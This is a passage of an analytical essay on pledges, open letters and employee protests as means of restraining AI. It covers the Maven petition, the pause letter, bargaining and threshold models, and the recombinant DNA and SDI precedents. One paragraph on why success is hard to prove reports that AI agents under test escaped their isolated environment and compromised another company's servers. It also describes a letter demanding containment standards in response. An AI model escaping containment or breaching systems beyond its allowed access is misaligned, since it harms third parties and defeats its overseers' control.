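# Researcher Pledges, Open Letters and Employee Protests as Means of Restraining AI

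## Pledges, open letters and protests: definitions and tests of success

Since 2015, AI researchers and technology workers have used pledges, open letters, signed statements and employee protests to try to restrain the development and use of AI. None of these has the force of law. Participants publicly support a demand or belief, sometimes at risk to their jobs, hoping to change what a company, a government or their own profession does.

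The series began in January 2015, when Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed a letter in favour of research to keep AI safe and beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, includes that letter and many later ones in its collection *FLI Open Letters*. The early campaigns were mainly about weapons. Researchers asked for a ban on autonomous weapons in July 2015, and in 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in a Pentagon drone programme. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, attention moved to the pace of AI development. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, asked the US government to help build the means to slow that pace.

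### Who bears the cost

The four forms are easiest to tell apart by who would have to give something up if the signers got their way.

A pledge is a public promise that binds the signer. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised not to take part in or support building, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Some signers give up much more than others. ClearPath Robotics, a robot maker and one of the first to sign, turned away possible customers, while a researcher whom no arms company would have hired gave up very little.

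An open letter is a signed request that someone else act. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter has received 31,810 signatures, but almost none of the signers ran such a laboratory, so they were asking others to pause their work.

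In a statement, people assert a belief without asking any named party for a specific act. The best-known example, published in the non-profit Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), is that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not directly require anyone to give anything up, so the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all signed, could go on training models without breaking their word.

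An employee protest is collective action by workers against a decision by their employer, through a petition, a walkout, resignations or a union. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai about Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. The full text is in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. They demanded that Google cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology. Google would bear the cost of both. The protesters risk dismissal, and American labour law protects them only in part. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog essay from late 2026, an employer may not fire workers for organising or for striking over workplace conditions, but workers who strike over a safety issue with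 no bearing on the workplace lose that protection.

Many documents mix the forms, and their titles can mislead. The organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) call it a statement, but its signers, employees of frontier developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and a request to a named party makes it an open letter. It was hardly an employee protest, since the signers opposed no decision of their employers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among them. The weapons pledge of 2018 also mixes forms, because its signers called on governments to pass laws.

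### Four outcomes

Whether a declaration worked depends on the result being judged. The clearest result is that the company or government the signers addressed decides to do what they requested. A public announcement usually shows whether and when that happened.

A separate test is whether the decision outlived the attention or became a rule, such as a published policy, a contract term or a law. A company can cancel a contract while the press is watching and take a similar one a few years later. Rules can take many years to secure. In September 2026, eleven years after researchers first asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty, the Future of Life Institute reported.

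A company's recruitment can change regardless of what it decides, as people resign, turn down offers or join a rival. In 2018, Google employees warned Pichai that Maven would damage the company's "ability to compete for talent". Evidence of this effect comes from surveys and from the movement of staff between employers, and it takes years to build up.

Legitimacy is a concern's standing with officials, colleagues and the public. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, the organisers of the 2023 statement hoped to bring the risk of extinction from AI further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. One sign of a shift is a change in who will sign. Computer scientists were signing in 2015, while the endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors'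 union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

The pause letter of March 2023 failed to bring about a pause, but the concern behind it clearly gained legitimacy over the following years. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that research continued and that current systems are far more powerful than the original GPT-4. Yet two months after the letter, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) noted, hundreds of executives and academics signed the extinction statement, including the heads of laboratories that had just declined to pause. By November 2026 the demand for a pause had reached Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, wanted legislators to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". It is harder to determine how much the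 letter contributed to this change, because the models themselves were also becoming more alarming.

### Why success is hard to prove

Even when a company grants a demand in full, this proves little by itself about the letter's effect, because nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the letter. An executive who drops a contract after a petition may have been about to drop it anyway. Public opinion raises the same problem. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, it cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future. So a similar majority in a later poll could not be attributed to the statement.

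Letters also tend to appear around the same time as scandals. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that provides tools for building AI applications. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, and a caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the two, although the signers' text does not mention the incident and focuses on the automation of AI research. That autumn 463 experts from 34 countries signed another letter, which asked developers to cut models with hacking abilities off from outside networks by default and called for an international body to set containment standards and record failures, as dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported. A University of Toronto professor, quoted by the Russian site iXBT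 in *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), said that fears about models breaking containment had directly prompted this letter. If governments now create such a body, the breach may have influenced them more than the letter did. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was already discussing a similar international council.

Officials can face opposing pressure in the same week. According to Willison, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, 235 companies signed a letter coordinated by Microsoft against restrictions on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An official who then does nothing may have ignored both letters or been persuaded by the companies' letter.

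The record also overrepresents successes. Campaigners retell the cases that ended well, and journalists prefer letters with famous names. The Future of Life Institute's own collection includes a 2019 letter on autonomous weapons from health professionals that has 276 signatures, but histories of the subject seldom mention it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin calls the record of pressure on these companies "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" while urging more people to take up the work. He may well be right, but a fair estimate of the success rate must also count the forgotten letters.

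Finally, companies seldom explain their decisions, and the explanations they do give are open to dispute. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Huo (2026) reports both sides in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, have since published their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, where they deny being the source of a leak to the press. Wiblin adds that each of them reported a different reason for the dismissal, and that OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust without specifying it. If outsiders cannot establish why a company fired three people who are willing to talk, they will have more trouble establishing why it quietly let a contract lapse.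 A company that gives in to a petition also has a motive to attribute its decision to something else, since openly conceding might invite another petition.

### What helps

The order of events can at least rule out causes, and it is unusually clear in Google's 2018 case. Staff first objected internally, and Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, assured them that the technology would not "operate or fly drones". The public letter came in April. In May about a dozen employees resigned, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, and academics backed the protest in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. On 7 June Google published principles that excluded AI weapons but left room for other military work. So internal complaint had won only assurances, and the principles followed public pressure.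 Casilli (2018), who signed the academics' letter, wrote in *An open letter to tell Google to commit* that the principles came "following our joint action". That is the correct order, but it does not show how much credit belongs to the employees' letter, the resignations, the academics or the press.

Dates and signature counts need checking before they are used as evidence. The web page for the 2015 weapons letter bears the date 9 February 2016, though the organisers announced it on 28 July 2015. Counts also grow over time. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others at the launch, and the total now stands at 34,378. The Google letter had more than 3,100 signatures in The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* and over 4,000 in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000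 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Pairing an early decision with a later count would make the pressure look greater than it was.

Internal documents are better evidence of motive than press releases, because managers write them for colleagues and usually before they know how things will turn out. But these documents reach the public through leaks and lawsuits, and whoever releases them chooses which ones. Outsiders can read Greene's assurance, for example, because the protesters quoted it in the Google letter.

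Comparing similar cases with different results can also help. Google's staff petitioned Pichai about military work in 2018 and again in April 2026, when hundreds of the company's AI researchers urged him to refuse classified work for the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The company and the chief executive were the same both times, so neither can by itself explain a different answer. Other possible explanations are changes in the number of signers, the market and the government's demands. Comparing several companies in the same year holds the market constant while the employer varies. Because the cases are few and differ in several respects at once, these comparisons are better at ruling out explanations than confirming one.

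### The main declarations, 2015 to 2026

Dates are those of the announcement where the page's own date differs. Where a row has two counts of signers, the earlier comes first.

| Date | Declaration | Signers | Addressee | Demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2015 | Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial AI | Over 150 at launch; later 11,251 | AI researchers | Research on benefits and pitfalls of AI | Future of Life Institute |
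| Jul 2015 | Autonomous Weapons Open Letter | Over 12,700 at launch; later 34,378 | None named | Ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Tegmark; Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | 5,720 | The AI field | Shared principles for AI research and governance | Future of Life Institute |
| Aug 2017 | Letter from AI and robotics companies | 110 | States party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Protection from lethal autonomous weapons | Future of Life Institute |
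| Apr 2018 | Google employees' letter on Project Maven | Over 3,100; later over 4,000 | Sundar Pichai | End Maven; never build warfare technology | Global News |
| May 2018 | Academics' letter in support of Google employees | Scholars and researchers | Google and Alphabet leaders | End the Maven contract; develop no military technology | ICRAC |
| Jul 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | Over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals at launch; later 5,218 signatures | The signers; also governments | No part in lethal autonomous weapons; laws against them | Future of Life Institute (2018); Future of Life Institute |
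| Mar 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | 31,810 | All AI laboratories; failing them, governments | Pause of at least six months in training systems beyond GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Hundreds of executives and academics | None named | Extinction risk as a global priority | Center for AI Safety |
| Feb 2024 | Letter with The Elders on existential threats | 2,672 | World leaders | Action on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI | Future of Life Institute |
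| Autumn 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | 134,015 | None named | Prohibition until scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Future of Life Institute |
| Mar 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Unions, religious and civil-society groups | None named | Humans in charge of AI | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
| Apr 2026 | Google staff letter on classified work | Hundreds, by the organisers' count | Sundar Pichai | Refusal of classified military workloads | Bloomberg |
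| Jul 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | 1,171 in an early copy; 1,324 by 2 August | US government | Support for international tools to pace automated AI development | *Pacing the Frontier*; Willison |
| Oct 2026 | Letter on containing cyber-capable models | 463 experts from 34 countries | Developers and governments | Isolation by default; an international body; public incident reports | dpa-AFX |

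## Why a signature could change a decision: bargaining, expertise and cost

Signing a letter gives a person no formal power over the company or government that receives it, so a letter can change a decision only by changing what the decision-maker believes or the consequences of refusing. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applies three explanations to the campaigns of 2013 to 2019 over autonomous weapons, AI ethics and safety, and the conduct of technology companies. Experts may persuade executives and officials because they know more. Employees may win concessions because they are expensive to lose. Or employees may be able to block a change of policy because it needs their consent.

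For each explanation, Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, took a list of conditions for success from earlier scholars and found that the AI community mostly met them. But he could not tell whether AI talent would stay scarce or whether researchers would stay united, and he thought the future of this activism depended on both.

### Experts who persuade

Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should follow. The idea took its standard form in a 1992 journal issue introduced by Peter Haas. Officials who face a new or technical problem often do not know their own interests in it, so they turn to people who seem to understand it. How those people describe the problem affects which responses look sensible.

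Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, retells William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis's case study of trade in services. Governments did not at first discuss services as part of trade, and they thought that liberalising them was risky. A network of experts convinced them that liberalisation would benefit everyone, and services entered the negotiations on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Once governments had accepted the idea, the experts' influence waned. In arms control, a closer precedent for AI, American experts helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles.

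Nobody makes threats in these cases, but the experts' authority is fragile. Their policy goals have to follow from their knowledge, and according to Cross they lose their standing with officials if they seem to have another motive. A roboticist who tells diplomats that a weapon cannot reliably distinguish a soldier from a farmer is drawing on expertise. If the same roboticist adds that no machine should decide to kill, many diplomats may agree, but the roboticist's expertise gives them no extra reason to.

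Belfield condensed Cross's review of the literature into five conditions, and judged that the AI community met all of them at the time:

- The issue should be uncertain and politically salient, and AI was both.
- The experts need access to decision-makers and a sense of what other parties will do. AI researchers had anticipated the positions of national delegations in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.
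- The field should have respected numbers, a technical subject and goals that fit the norms of existing institutions. Researchers could measure bias and error in machine learning, although nobody could count the victims of autonomous weapons before armies used them, which weakened the case for a ban.
- The experts should come in early, while officials are still settling the terms of the debate, or should concentrate on technical details. AI researchers had been doing so since 2015.
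- The experts should be credible, and more united and certain of their aims than their opponents.

He expected the researchers to keep their access and status. But he also expected AI to become less novel and the terms of the debate to become more fixed, so their opportunity for influence might shrink, though he did not think it would disappear. He was least sure about their unity, because the researchers who favoured working with the military might be the more cohesive group.

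Some of Belfield's verdicts look generous. According to Cross's review, experts do better on natural systems, such as the environment, than on social ones. AI is hardly a natural system, but Belfield argued that it at least involves technical systems as well as social ones. He conceded that the experts had not won a ban or stopped military research. Other scholars doubted that AI researchers were united enough to repeat what the arms control experts had done. Belfield replied that the researchers had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda, which is more a gain in legitimacy than a change of policy.

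Cross attributes a more basic objection to James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop: experts have little influence unless they join a political coalition, and then they bargain like everyone else. Cross herself expects persuasion to be harder where a change of policy would be expensive. By July 2026 a change would have been expensive, and even an official convinced by the researchers' warnings had to deal with the 235 companies that opposed restrictions on open-weight models.

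### Workers who are costly to lose

In bargaining, an executive who thinks the protesters are wrong may still give way because refusing would cost too much. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, define bargaining power as the ability to get an opponent to accept one's own terms. It depends on the costs each side can impose on the other for failing to agree, and on how well each can limit its own costs. A strike costs the employer sales and the union's members wages. The employer can reduce its losses by stockpiling goods beforehand or hiring replacements.

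Belfield considered five factors said to decide the balance of bargaining power, and thought that four favoured AI workers. First, strikers do better if the employer cannot stockpile its product, and software needs constant maintenance. Belfield added that Google depends on public goodwill, while Palantir sells to a few large clients and can ignore it more easily. Second, the technology of production helped workers, since a few managers cannot keep a research laboratory running. Third, replacements were scarce, and AI specialists with little or no industry experience were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Finally, the workers seemed fairly committed to acting together, and several had already resigned publicly over their employers' projects.

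Only the structure of bargaining favoured the employers. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking out even after they had left. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis explain that the US National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors from its protection, and that the courts and the labour board have added exceptions for managerial and confidential employees. The senior researchers whom a company most needs to keep may therefore be among the least protected when they organise.

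Belfield was right to treat the supply of AI talent as an open question. Estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide ran from 22,400 to 300,000, so nobody knew how scarce they were. Governments were funding more doctorates, and many new graduates would arrive over the following years. Demand might rise just as fast. But if companies moved from research to applying existing methods, they could manage with less skilled staff.

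A larger workforce might also be less united. The researchers of 2018 had spent years attending the same small conferences, and newcomers would not share that background, although university courses in AI ethics might make them more willing to object. The growth of the field could therefore weaken workers by making each of them easier to replace and by making it harder for them to act together.

Five years later the prospects looked worse. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, reported some evidence that AI companies were doing more military work and meeting less resistance from their staff. That evidence was thin, came from outside the academic literature, and predates the Google petition of April 2026. Even a real decline in protest could have several causes, including more available replacements, greater fear of dismissal, and a change in employees'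 views of the military.

#### Exit and voice

A worker who objects to a decision can leave or complain, which Hirschman (1970) called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. The two can reinforce each other, since a complaint carries more weight when the worker could easily find a job elsewhere. An exit threat is a believable prospect that workers will leave if their employer refuses their demands.

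Threatening to resign can strengthen a protest, but actually resigning can weaken it. Hirschman observed that in cases such as public schools and Nigeria's railways, complaints lost their force because the most demanding customers had gone elsewhere. Suppose that 40 of a laboratory's 400 researchers oppose a military contract. Ten of them resign, leaving 30 opponents, and the company replaces the ten with people who knew about the contract when they took the job. The next petition starts from a weaker position. A few resignations can make the threat of more resignations believable, but a large wave removes the people who would have organised the next protest.

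### Workers whose consent is needed

Belfield's third explanation, in an appendix, comes from the political scientist Tsebelis. In Tsebelis's theory, every new policy changes the status quo and needs the agreement of certain actors, called veto players. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart and when each is more united internally.

Belfield identified three players in the American dispute over military AI: the government, company managers and employees. Managers and officials had apparently thought there were only two, and the 2018 protests surprised them. Although three is still a small number, the players' positions were far apart and the employees were fairly united. Both factors helped preserve a status quo in which the best-known AI companies did little work on autonomous weapons. Here too, he could not say whether the employees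 would stay united.

This explanation is the weakest of the three. Tsebelis designed the framework to compare political systems, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) treats it as the main theoretical competitor to Arend Lijphart's work on the same subject. In a political system, the constitution or the make-up of a coalition determines whose agreement a law needs. Employees have no such position, because managers can overrule them. They hold a veto only if their departure would do enough damage, and that kind of veto is the same thing as bargaining power. The government does not need any particular company's consent either. If one company's staff object, the government can hire any other company that is willing.

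The framework does add the useful point that preventing a change is easier than bringing one about. Employees who oppose a new contract or a renewal are defending the status quo, so they should expect to succeed more often than those who want their company to give up an established line of business.

### What a signature costs, and who signs

Executives cannot see which signers would resign, and every signer has a reason to sound determined. Risk helps to separate them, because people without the conviction are less likely to sign when signing is dangerous. In an invented company of 1,000 people, 50 would leave over a contract and would sign any letter against it. If signing is safe, 380 colleagues who would never resign may sign as well, so the letter has 430 signatures and the chance that any one signer would leave is about 12 percent. If signing is dangerous and only 48 of those colleagues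 join in, the letter has 98 signatures and the chance is about 51 percent. Both letters include all 50 people who would leave, but the company can get a much better idea of who they are from the shorter one.

Signing carries risks at work. The organisers interviewed for *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), a study of labour organising in the American technology industry, described worse performance reviews and damaged relations with their managers. One saw a colleague's previously praised projects cancelled after the campaign became public. Others feared the contempt of their co-workers. According to *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), retaliation through firings and mass layoffs has become increasingly common. If so, a signature now shows more conviction than it did in 2018, and a drop in signatures does not prove that fewer people object.

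One criticism that Cross records is that experts may be pursuing their own professional interests. A researcher who gives up a salary to issue a warning answers this criticism better than a chief executive who signs a statement and carries on as before. But the sacrifice shows only that the researcher is sincere, and the warning may still be mistaken.

Whether people sign also depends on how many others have done so. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the share of a group they would have to see join in before joining too. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. In his example of a riot, instigators have a threshold of zero, while cautious people may wait until 80 or 90 percent of the crowd has joined. Signing a letter works similarly, since a company can easily punish one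 signer but will find it much harder to punish a thousand.

Small differences can then produce very different results. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 acts first, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person acts alone, although the two crowds are almost identical.

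The number of signatures on a letter is a poor measure of how many employees agree with it. Employees at two companies may be equally discontented, yet one company may produce a petition with thousands of names and the other none, depending on who was willing to sign first. Organisers can improve their chances by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only once there are many. People who sign only once it is safe are also less likely to resign, so the last thousand signatures usually add less to the threat of resignations than the first hundred.

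### Substitution and the conditional pledge

A refusal achieves little if someone else will do the work. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis note that strikers in ordinary unions can lose their jobs to subcontractors in other countries even if they are more productive than their replacements. In AI, a company may hire another engineer, and a government may turn to another company. Automating AI research, a prospect that worried the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, would also make researchers easier to replace.

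Suppose a weapons project needs 20 specialists and only 30 people have the skills. If five refuse, 25 remain and the project goes ahead. The five have given up jobs without stopping it, and anyone who foresees this will not refuse. The project falls short only if at least 11 refuse, leaving 19 or fewer.

One possible solution is a conditional pledge, which binds only when enough people have signed it, in this case 11. A trusted third party could hold the names and publish them when the eleventh person signs. Until then nobody has to turn down any work, and afterwards the signers know that their refusal will stop the project. Companies could also use conditional pledges. A company that would not give up a military contract while its rivals were free to take it might agree to do so if they all made the same promise.

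A conditional pledge relies on an estimate of how many people could do the work. If the true number is 40, a pledge that takes effect at 11 signatures leaves 29 people available and fails. The employer can also train more people. Once the pledge takes effect, each signer may be tempted to break it, since the few who remain available can ask for very high pay. Because signers give up nothing until enough others join, a signature on a conditional pledge shows less conviction than one on an unconditional promise.

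### An illustrative model

A simple model can bring these ideas together. It is an illustration, and all the figures in it are invented. A company compares what it would lose by refusing the signers with what it would lose by yielding to them, and it yields when

q × n × c + r > v

Here n is the number of signers, q is the chance that each of them leaves if the company rejects their demand, and c is the cost of replacing one of them, so nqc is the expected cost of departures. The damage to the company's reputation is r. The value of the contested work, v, includes any harm the company would suffer if the government retaliated for its refusal to do the work.

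| Case | n | q | c | q × n × c | r | Cost of refusing the signers | v | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad petition | 3,000 | 1% | $0.2m | $6m | $5m | $11m | $15m | Refuses |
| Twelve specialists | 12 | 50% | $10m | $60m | $5m | $65m | $15m | Yields |
| Twelve specialists, with government retaliation | 12 | 50% | $10m | $60m | $5m | $65m | $115m | Refuses |
| Broad petition, more willing to leave | 3,000 | 2% | $0.2m | $12m | $5m | $17m | $15m | Yields |

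In the first case, 3,000 signers fail to change the company's decision about a contract because it expects only 30 of them to leave and can replace each one for $200,000. Twelve specialists succeed over the same contract because the company expects six of them to leave, and each would cost $10 million to replace. If the government then threatens to withdraw $100 million of other business, the specialists fail too. They would need 23 signers to win, and there may not be that many specialists.

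The three explanations concern different parts of the formula. Bargaining power depends on q, n and c, and c is low when workers are easy to replace. Expertise mainly affects v, since an executive who comes to believe that a system is unreliable or dangerous will value the contract less. A letter to a government relies almost entirely on persuasion and reputation, because the signers do not work for the government and so cannot threaten to quit.

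The formula leaves out several factors. Losing a whole team may hurt a company far more than losing the same number of people from different departments, because a team can take a project's knowledge with it. Executives may also fear that one concession will invite the next petition, which would raise v. Some may share the protesters' views and need no pressure. The formula also predicts only what the company does, not whether the work stops, since a rival may take over a contract that the signers got the company to drop.

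### Predictions, and how the model could mislead

Four conditions should favour success:

- The signers name a specific decision. The company then weighs one contract, and v stays small. A demand that it never build any warfare technology puts every future contract into v.
- One person or body can grant the demand. A request to every AI laboratory at once has to overcome each laboratory's v, and each has reason to fear that the others will carry on.
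- The exit threat is believable, because signers have already resigned or paid some other price, or could easily find work elsewhere.
- Neither the workers nor the company are easy to replace. If only the workers are hard to replace, the company may yield, but the work will probably go to a competitor.

All four should matter less as v grows, so the same company should be harder to influence when a government is prepared to punish it.

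Belfield reports an early case that fits. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. The demand was specific, a single institution could grant it, and the researchers could easily carry out their threat. But if KAIST had never intended to build the weapons, v was close to zero and almost any letter would have worked.

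A weakness of the model is that outsiders can rarely observe q or r, so they can choose values that fit any outcome, and fitting an outcome this way does not explain it. If a company yields, they can say that many of the signers must have been ready to leave, and if it refuses, they can say that the threat was empty. For example, the broad petition in the table fails when q is 1 percent and succeeds when it is 2 percent, a difference no outsider could detect.

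Belfield's conclusions have a similar problem. He took his lists of conditions from earlier scholars, but he applied them to the AI community only after its main successes, and found most of the conditions favourable. His survey also includes the 2018 letters against technology companies' work for American immigration agencies, which had no such clear success. The signers of those letters worked in the same labour market, for companies that relied on much the same skills. Conditions present in both cases cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

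The remedy is to estimate each quantity from evidence that predates the decision. Past resignations, such as the dozen or so over Google's Maven contract in 2018, set a minimum for the number of people willing to leave. Surveys of willingness to leave can help, although people do not always do what they say they will. Published contract values and recorded government threats can be used to estimate v. The damage to reputation, r, is the hardest to estimate in advance, so explanations that rely mainly on it deserve suspicion.

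These estimates will still be rough, so the model is more useful for comparing cases than for predicting a single one. There would be reason to doubt it if companies regularly gave up valuable, government-backed work after petitions from staff who were easy to replace and had shown no sign of leaving, or if they kept contracts worth little to them while scarce specialists resigned in large numbers.

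Cases where a company refuses its employees' demands are better evidence of how many signers would actually quit than cases where it gives in. After a refusal, outsiders can count how many signers have left a year later. If the company gives in, the signers stay, so nobody learns how many would have left.

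## Pledges to refuse work: recombinant DNA, missile defence and autonomous weapons

Researchers can keep a pledge to refuse certain work without anyone's consent, but the pledge restrains the technology only if few other people will do the work instead, or if a funder or government turns it into a rule for everyone. Molecular biologists made such pledges in 1974 and American physicists did in 1985. Both cases are old enough to compare with the pledges that AI researchers have since made about weapons.

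### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a simple way of copying foreign DNA in bacteria, which allowed many laboratories to do such experiments. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to help.

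Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. They promised to put off two kinds of experiment and asked scientists everywhere to do the same. One kind gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other joined DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the following year.

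About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, held that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated risk rose. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. Watson, who had signed the letter, now argued for dropping the restrictions. In June 1976 the NIH issued similar guidelines and made them a condition of its grants. Within three years it began to relax them because the feared accidents had not happened.

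Researchers appear to have kept to the moratorium, even outside the United States, although nobody monitored them. They gave up little, because it delayed two types of experiment by several months and they knew that a meeting would soon settle what came next. Colleagues could also see that the signers were making a sacrifice, since the signers could have done the experiments early themselves. In the longer run, grants mattered most, because a biologist who ignored the letter risked only disapproval, but one who ignored the guidelines could lose the money that paid for the laboratory.

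On a less flattering reading, the biologists gave up a little to keep control of the rest. Outsiders tried to take some of that control. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard for several months while a panel of residents studied it, and the next year Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. The guidelines also did not bind private companies, which were just starting to use the technique. Even on this reading, the pledge changed how laboratories worked, partly because the scientists and their funder wanted much the same thing.

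### The boycott of missile defence research

The physicists of 1985 wanted to stop a programme that their government was determined to expand. In March 1983 President Reagan had called on scientists to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), called Star Wars by its critics. Steve Nadis wrote in the magazine Science for the People in 1988 that the programme's budget was $980 million in 1983 and that $5.7 billion was proposed for 1988, more than the research budget proposed for NASA.

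James Ionson, who ran SDI's office for basic research, told university researchers that their participation would lend the programme prestige and help persuade Congress to fund it. MIT's president, Paul Gray, quoted in Physics Today, called this an attempt to use universities as "political instruments". The presidents of MIT and Caltech had also objected when the SDI organisation used their universities' names for a research consortium in which only a couple of their professors took part. The project's wording then changed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*.

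The boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to deny the programme both scientists' labour and their endorsement. In the summer of 1985 David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund at Cornell and John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois began circulating petitions, which they later merged. Signers of the Cornell petition, which Physics Today printed that July, argued that the programme and its political acceptance depended on individual scientists, and pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's ‘star wars’*, Kogut said he hoped to slow the programme's growth so that Congress would have time to think again.

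#### How many signed

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Kogut reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that 57 percent of the faculty at the 20 leading physics departments had signed. By January 1988, Nadis counted over 7,000 signers in the United States, including 19 Nobel laureates in physics or chemistry, and over 12,000 worldwide. He also listed 112 American physical science and engineering departments where at least half of the faculty had signed. In Britain, Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reported that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments the campaign reached had signed by November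 1986.

These figures all come from the organisers. But SDI officials did not dispute the number of signers, only whether they mattered.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists picked at random from the American Physical Society's membership directory. The physicists opposed deploying a missile shield by 62 percent to 23, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 percent to 21. Most therefore shared the boycott's aim while supporting the kind of work its signers refused to do. Jack Ruina of MIT was also deeply worried by SDI, but he objected to the boycott as a method. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged extreme caution in restraining university research and pressuring colleagues.

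#### Recruitment

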